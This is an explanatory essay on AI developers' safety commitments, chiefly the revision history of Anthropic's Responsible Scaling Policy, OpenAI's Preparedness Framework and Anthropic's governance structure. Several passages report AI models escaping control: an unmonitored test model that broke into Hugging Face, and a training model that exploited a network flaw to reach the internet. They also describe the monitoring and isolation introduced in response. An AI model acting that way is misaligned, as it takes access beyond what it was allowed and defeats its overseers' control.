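# Who may change AI safety commitments, and by what process

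## What a safety commitment is and the ways it can be changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risk of catastrophe from its models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new texts and finds that the pledge has been removed. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. The change did not need approval from anyone outside the company. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved it unanimously, according to a TIME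 report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

AI developers, legislatures and governments have made many safety commitments since 2023, about which tests to run, how to guard a model against theft and when to hold one back. Most of the people who drafted them expected to learn more and to want changes. So each commitment has a rule of change, explicit or not, for who may alter it and by what steps. People who agree on a commitment often disagree about its rule of change.

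### Commitments, frameworks and if-then rules

A safety commitment is a published or legally binding statement that an actor will take, or refrain from, a specified action to limit the risks of AI. This definition excludes ambitions, because a developer that misses one has done less than it hoped but has not gone back on its word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which explains the February rewrite of the policy, describes some of the company's plans as public goals on which it will grade itself, and says they are not "hard commitments".

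Developers collect their commitments in a safety framework, a document that lists which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

The early frameworks center on the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until it is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious person to the point of having a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the coaching. It may store the model only where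 terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds them can strip out its trained refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy of it. The rule appeals partly because people who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on it, since those who expect a long wait expect it to require little beyond the testing.

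Someone can later change any part of such a rule: the description of the capability, the test for it, the required safeguard, or the consequence when the safeguard is missing. The test is the least reliable part. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which is to give novices the model and see whether they build and release the weapon. Developers mostly rely on easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but passing them does not show that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, and it cannot show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Whoever judges whether a model has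 crossed the threshold therefore has some power over the commitment, even without changing its wording.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Most of the others originated with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published frameworks after the summit.

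Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate.

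The signatories also agreed on how their approaches may change, as the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows. Their approaches "may evolve", but a company that changes its approach must publish the change and its reasons. This rule covers paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV, which contains the pledge not to deploy. On a plain reading, each signatory may revise even that pledge on its own and need only explain the change publicly. The text could also be read more strictly, so that signatories may change only their methods and not the "outcomes" they committed to, such as managing risks effectively. The signatories named no court or committee to decide between these readings.

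### Where commitments are fixed

Anthropic's policy and the Seoul text are different kinds of instrument. The kind of instrument determines much about how a commitment can be enforced and revised, even without a specific clause on either.

| Instrument | What makes it binding | Who can enforce it | Who can change it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's word, and management's authority over staff | Management and the board; outsiders only through criticism, unless a statute adds penalties | The company |
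| Corporate charter | Company law | Usually shareholders or directors, through the courts; for a charity, a public official such as an attorney general | Usually the directors and shareholders together |
| Agreement between companies or with a government | Contract law if the parties made a contract, otherwise their word | The other parties, with help from a court only if there is a contract | All the parties, though a signatory to a voluntary pledge can simply leave |
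| Statute or regulation | The law of the state | Regulators, public lawyers and courts | The legislature, or an agency acting under powers the legislature gave it |
| Treaty | International law, resting on each state's consent | The other states, and any court or inspectorate the treaty creates | The states that are parties to it |

A company may still slightly limit its own power to change a commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's structure. The company must publish the new text, with a log of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. Consulting the Trust is a weaker requirement than getting its consent, and if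 the company publishes the text only on the day it takes effect, outsiders have no time to object beforehand.

A charter is harder to change than a policy mainly because shareholders, as well as the board, have to vote on the change. Where the same few people control the board and the shares, much of that difference disappears.

Voluntary agreements with governments have little record of enforcement. Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, which Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* describes as voluntary. At the Bletchley summit that November, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed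 access. Only about half a year had passed, so some of this may have been delay rather than refusal, but in either case the institute had no contract it could enforce in court.

Statutes can also let the state enforce safety policies that companies write themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic handles these duties in a separate compliance document, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become enforceable by the state.

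Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty by default amend it by agreement, and an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it.

### Five ways of changing one pledge

Under OpenAI's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on its risk scale once safeguards were in place. Suppose a developer that has made this pledge finishes a model that scores "high" and wants to release it anyway.

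The developer could amend the pledge by permanently changing its text. For example, the board might add the words "unless a competitor has already released a comparable model". Everyone can read the new wording, which also applies to every later model. A careful developer also publishes a redline, a copy that marks each change from the previous version.

A company could also make an adjustment, which is a change to a number, definition or technical annex by a lighter procedure than an amendment. Suppose an annex sets the line between "medium" and "high" at five laboratory tasks out of ten, and the safety team moves it to seven. A model that completes six tasks drops from "high" to "medium", although the wording of the pledge hasn't changed. Anthropic's board must approve every change to its policy, so strictly speaking the company has no lighter procedure. In October 2024 it got a similar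 effect by removing the tests from the policy, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Even a small edit can be a material change, meaning one that alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. In May 2025, Anthropic's page of policy updates recorded a "minor revision" to a footnote (Anthropic, 2026). The company's security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. This was a material change, whether or not it was justified. Anthropic argued that the threats in question did not call for protection against such people.

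The developer could instead grant a waiver, which is permission not to follow the commitment in a particular case while its text stays the same. For example, the chief executive might let this one model go to a government agency for six months, while the full pledge still applies to the next model. Sometimes the drafters set the conditions for an exception in advance, in an escape clause. Anthropic's first policy had one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that the clause in the second version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. They conclude that all of the company's commitments had been conditional in principle, which many readers had missed.

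Reinterpretation changes how people apply a commitment without changing its text. Our developer's compliance officer might decide that giving forty chosen customers access is not "deployment". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgment calls. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in its policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to update the policy first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been. But a reinterpretation leaves no edits in the text for outsiders to find, and they learned of this one because the company chose to report it.

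Last, the developer could withdraw from the commitment or agreement altogether, by taking the framework off its website or announcing that it no longer considers itself a party. The Seoul text has no procedure for leaving, so a signatory could also just stop acting on it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 was formally an amendment, because the policy survived, but for anyone who cared mainly about the pause pledge it was closer to a withdrawal.

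### Why the rule of change affects how binding a commitment is

If the developer's chief executive can delete the pledge on the day the model scores "high", the pledge will mostly stop releases that the chief executive already wanted to stop. Some restraint remains because a public retreat is embarrassing. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old pledge raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards. If deletion instead requires ninety days' notice, or the votes of trustees who gain nothing from the release, the pledge can hold even when the chief executive wants to release the model.

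However, the strictness of the amendment procedure is by itself a poor guide to how firm a commitment is, because a developer in a hurry will look for the easiest way out. A charter provision that only a two-thirds vote can amend gives little protection if one officer can waive it or decide what it means. Vague wording also weakens a commitment, since a promise only to consider a pause is nearly impossible to break, whoever has the power to amend it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development.

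A commitment is not necessarily better because it is harder to change. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. After a year, Anthropic reported that this schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and it changed the interval to six months. If Anthropic had been unable to change the rule, the tests would probably have been worse. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement like this from a weakening of the commitment.

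There are five main views on who should be able to revise a safety commitment. Some people would leave revision to the developer alone. Others would require the consent of a guardian body, meaning a board committee, trust or foundation inside the company charged with protecting its mission. Others want public authorities to decide. A fourth group would allow changes only by the parties to a commitment acting together, and a fifth would let a neutral technical body, an expert organisation independent of those the commitment binds, revise some of the terms. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers who revise alone weaken their commitments, whether slower procedures can keep up with AI, and whether a commitment can hold when rivals do not keep it.

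## The view that developers should revise their own commitments

Under the company policies described so far, the developer that wrote a commitment can also rewrite it. Anthropic and OpenAI both defend this arrangement, at least for now. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "living document", and OpenAI used the same words about its Preparedness Framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025).

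The main argument for letting developers revise their own commitments is that they are usually the first to find out that a threshold is set at the wrong level, because they run the tests and watch their models during training. The early thresholds were also guesses about models that nobody had built yet.

Several of Anthropic's guesses turned out badly. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that such abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not warrant those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a model and the danger threshold, to warn the company well before further scaling carried a model across. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in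 one area to establish that buffer, and that it had relied partly on "rough predictions". Testing methods were not advanced enough to produce a confident figure, so if Anthropic had been unable to amend the rule, it would have remained publicly committed to a number it did not know how to calculate.

Revision can also fill gaps. The October 2024 version, for example, added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The power to revise may make early commitments more ambitious, because a company that could never correct a mistake would be wise to promise very little.

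All this is a good argument for letting the developer draft the changes, but a weaker one for letting it approve them, because an outside body could review the same evidence about the sixfold buffer and reach the same conclusion. The developer knows best whether a rule is too strict, but it also has the most to gain from finding that it is, because the safeguards cost it money and slow it down.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

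Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, so they provide a good record of how a developer uses its power to revise its own commitments. Revisions are "proposed by the CEO and RSO" (the Responsible Scaling Officer) and "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust), a rule that has hardly changed since September 2023. The latest known version is 3.4, the eighth revision. The table draws on Anthropic's changelog.

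| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More general requirements for tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI research; longer interval between evaluations |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider threat covered by the security standard |
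| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | One case excluded from the AI research threshold; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

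Versions 1 and 2 of Anthropic's policy relied on AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. In May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build these defenses and that they proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

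The levels above that were harder. Williams and Freund read the early versions as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability without adequate safeguards. By early 2026 this was no longer a remote possibility. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, but would not necessarily have forced a pause.

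### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 removed the pledge not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It also dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future safety levels, which Anthropic had come to find "overly rigid". The company now uses the levels only to describe the protections it already has.

Two sets of measures replace the pledge. One is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other is what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two sometimes differ greatly. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing level 3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing such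 a model. That would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard for simpler weapons, but for the most advanced models it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. For example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure of effective scale, doubled speed would mean an 81-fold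 improvement in a year, because two years of progress would fit into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all the competitors at this level can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

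The obligation to delay does not cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably the case that worries people most. There, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The obligation also requires clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, so it may never take effect if the company cannot tell how far along its competitors are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment.

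Much therefore depends on the definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. In version 3.4, it considered a situation in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That is a reasonable view of what the threshold was meant to cover, but the change is material because the promises to delay apply only to models that cross it.

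Anthropic replaced some of the old obligations with disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals and target dates, and the company says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat everything outsiders had found through its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Readers can compare the claimed result with the original wording, which remains in an archive, but Anthropic still judges for itself whether it met the goal.

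The other new instrument is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic must explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards a report describes if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, though it says it should try hard to make sure lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. If the company goes ahead largely because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic redacts information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

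Outsiders can learn more from these reports than from the earlier versions about how Anthropic weighs risks. But if a report shows that the risk is high, readers can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic can still be more cautious than its policy requires, and it has been. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. The Financial Times also reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary written by AI and reviewed by an editor. It is unclear which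 part, so this is weak evidence of how the new rules work in practice.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others that a dangerous threshold had been reached. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so the regulation Anthropic had hoped for was slow to come. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels. RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

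Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply with easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because quietly redefining the levels would have drawn much less criticism than openly retreating.

The main argument in the new text is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that the company didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

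Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change on different grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In his account, the original goals of such policies did not depend on "ironclad" commitments. He hoped governments would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation if they became willing to act. If they did not, those practices might be the best anyone could get. He also hoped the policies would lead developers to connect their tests to specific threats, and so build a shared understanding of the risks. A company can achieve much of this with a policy it later amends.

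These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to act cautiously when in doubt, as Anthropic says it did. Only the arguments about competition and about safeguards beyond one company's reach support dropping the pledge itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

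### The dispute over broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objects that people relied on the earlier promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives evidence for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that many of the thousands of people the company recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", and it works only if people believe what a company says about its conduct and act on it. A researcher who turned down another job in 2024 because of the pause pledge cannot undo that decision.

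Supporters of this view reply that Anthropic never promised to keep the pledge forever, and the early texts support them. When Anthropic announced the first version, it described the commitments as its best current guess and an early iteration to build on, and it named the people who could change them. It did not distinguish between the pledge and the technical details. In March 2025 it dropped another promise, to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Attentive readers therefore had reason to know that Anthropic could drop its commitments.

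But Anthropic also told readers that this commitment remained in place. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented version 2.0 as a more flexible policy that was still "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by defining the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Someone who read these documents in 2025 could fairly conclude that Anthropic would keep changing its methods but leave the pledge alone. The rule of change specified who could amend the policy, but that did not amount to a warning that they might remove its central promise.

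Readers also disagreed about what the promise had been. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant cites the standard description of an if-then commitment, under which a developer will delay "if needed" until its safeguards are ready. The commenter argues that it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are also not delaying". The discussion also includes a warning from later in the same piece that commitments might be too hard to enforce universally. While the pledge was still in force, another critic had complained that Anthropic presented its policy misleadingly, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to make one.

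So the reply rebuts the charge that Anthropic broke a promise of permanence, because Anthropic followed its own procedure and amended the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. The reply does much less to answer the complaint about reliance, which is largely about notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so employees, customers and lawmakers who had counted on the pledge had no warning of its removal. By its own account, the company faced no emergency. It could have published the draft a few months ahead, giving people time to object or change their plans, and still made the final decision itself.

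### OpenAI's tightening after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used the same power in 2026 to become stricter. Its previous major revision, in April 2025, had loosened some rules by lifting the limit of "medium" risk and allowing OpenAI to release "high" risk models with suitable precautions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the decisions to management. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

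In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

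OpenAI adopted the new safeguards before the new text. It introduced monitoring that checks every token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all its most capable models. By 7 August, the monitoring also covered every use of the new Astra model with outside tools. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

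On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

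OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest account of the new regime. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. These measures take time and computing power, and no outside body had to approve them. A developer that needed consent from a legislature or a group of rivals would probably not have had new monitoring running within weeks.

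OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November, three months after announcing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company still applied the existing framework when it classified Astra as "critical" for cyberattacks on 1 September. At the end of September it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not be the same document. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who approved the rewrite, or whether anyone has. The November account names the same bodies as the 2025 framework but is vaguer, saying that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee.

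For now, most of the tightening consists of practices that OpenAI has described on its website and could drop as quickly as it adopted them. If it decided next year that monitoring every token cost too much, it could stop without amending a published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties, confirms that the company intends to keep using and changing the Preparedness Framework for measures that go beyond the law.

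The incident also somewhat weakens the argument from knowledge. OpenAI knew more about the escaped model than any regulator did, but still misjudged it badly enough to leave it unmonitored. This suggests that developers need other people to check their judgment, though an outsider might not have done better in this case. Those people can only check it if the developer shares what it knows.

The strength of those checks at OpenAI is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements to let four organizations,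 Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, see unreleased models, source code and training data. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on AI safety. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI weakened this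 commitment without amending anything, because the pledge was a public statement by its chief executive and not part of any framework.

Neither company claims that developers should hold this power indefinitely. Anthropic's policy states that the best arrangement is "likely" one in which third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits and limits on the speed of AI development, and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want common limits, in their case on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could be adjusted as safety techniques improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes their case for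 setting such standards collectively instead of leaving them to each company. InfoCom notes that their proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

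## The view that a guardian inside the company should have to consent

A developer can create a guardian body inside the company and require that body's consent before management loosens any of its safety commitments. It does not have to wait for a law to do this. Supporters of this arrangement want the guardian's members to have no financial stake in the company.

The people who run a developer usually have a very large financial stake in it. The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing credits each of its seven co-founders with over 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), each holding was worth about $20 billion, although the figures include some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares he only votes for others. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according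 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so personal greed may not be the main worry. But they also face investors, customers and staff who lose out when a safeguard delays a release. A trustee with no shares can more easily refuse consent. And because the guardian already exists, it can act in days, while a legislature might need years.

### Notice, consultation, approval and veto

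A guardian's power depends on what the rule requires of management. If management only has to notify the guardian of a change, the guardian can complain about it. If management has to consult the guardian, it must hear the guardian's opinion before deciding, but may then ignore it.

Approval means that a change cannot take effect until the guardian agrees, so a guardian that does nothing blocks the change. Under a veto, the change goes ahead unless the guardian objects, so a guardian that is busy or badly informed will let it through. The power to appoint directors is less direct than either, since the guardian can only choose people it hopes will make the decision it wants.

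### How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows the board to put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders ordinarily elect the board and can replace it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to this legal form.

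The Trust is meant to have five trustees, and its arrangements are "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic", according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. The other members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

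The trustees hold a special share, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. It pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary stockholder business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, so they would have to persuade the directors to do it or elect directors who would. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss report based on the Wall Street Journal, says more broadly that the Trust can stop company decisions. For most decisions, the known way to do this is through the board. Directors elected by the Trust have the same legal duties as the others and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

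Even with the right to fill a majority of the board's seats, the Trust has lacked a majority of votes while one of those seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, counts seven board seats in early October. The Trust chose who filled four of them, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

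The board must consult the Trust about amendments to the safety policy but does not need its agreement. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the trustees to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic says it must also brief them regularly. Both the Trust and the board must approve any Risk Report that justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

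These are real powers of consent, but they exist only in the policy, which the board can amend as long as it consults the Trust first. The trustees therefore could not block an amendment that took away their power to refuse to approve a report.

### The founders' vote and the share classes

Anthropic registered its shares with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

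| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
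| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Only Class A and Class N give their holders a financial interest in the company. The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. No founder controls that share alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it and that a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders.

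The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. The Trust would keep its right to choose most directors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder.

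Who can change or abolish the Trust is harder to establish. The founders' 50.1% vote is not enough on its own, because it does not cover electing or removing the Trust's directors. Delaware law also normally requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and gives a class of stock its own vote on changes that harm its special rights. According to loops, the charter in force in early October also required the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, and no other clause let stockholders override the trustees.

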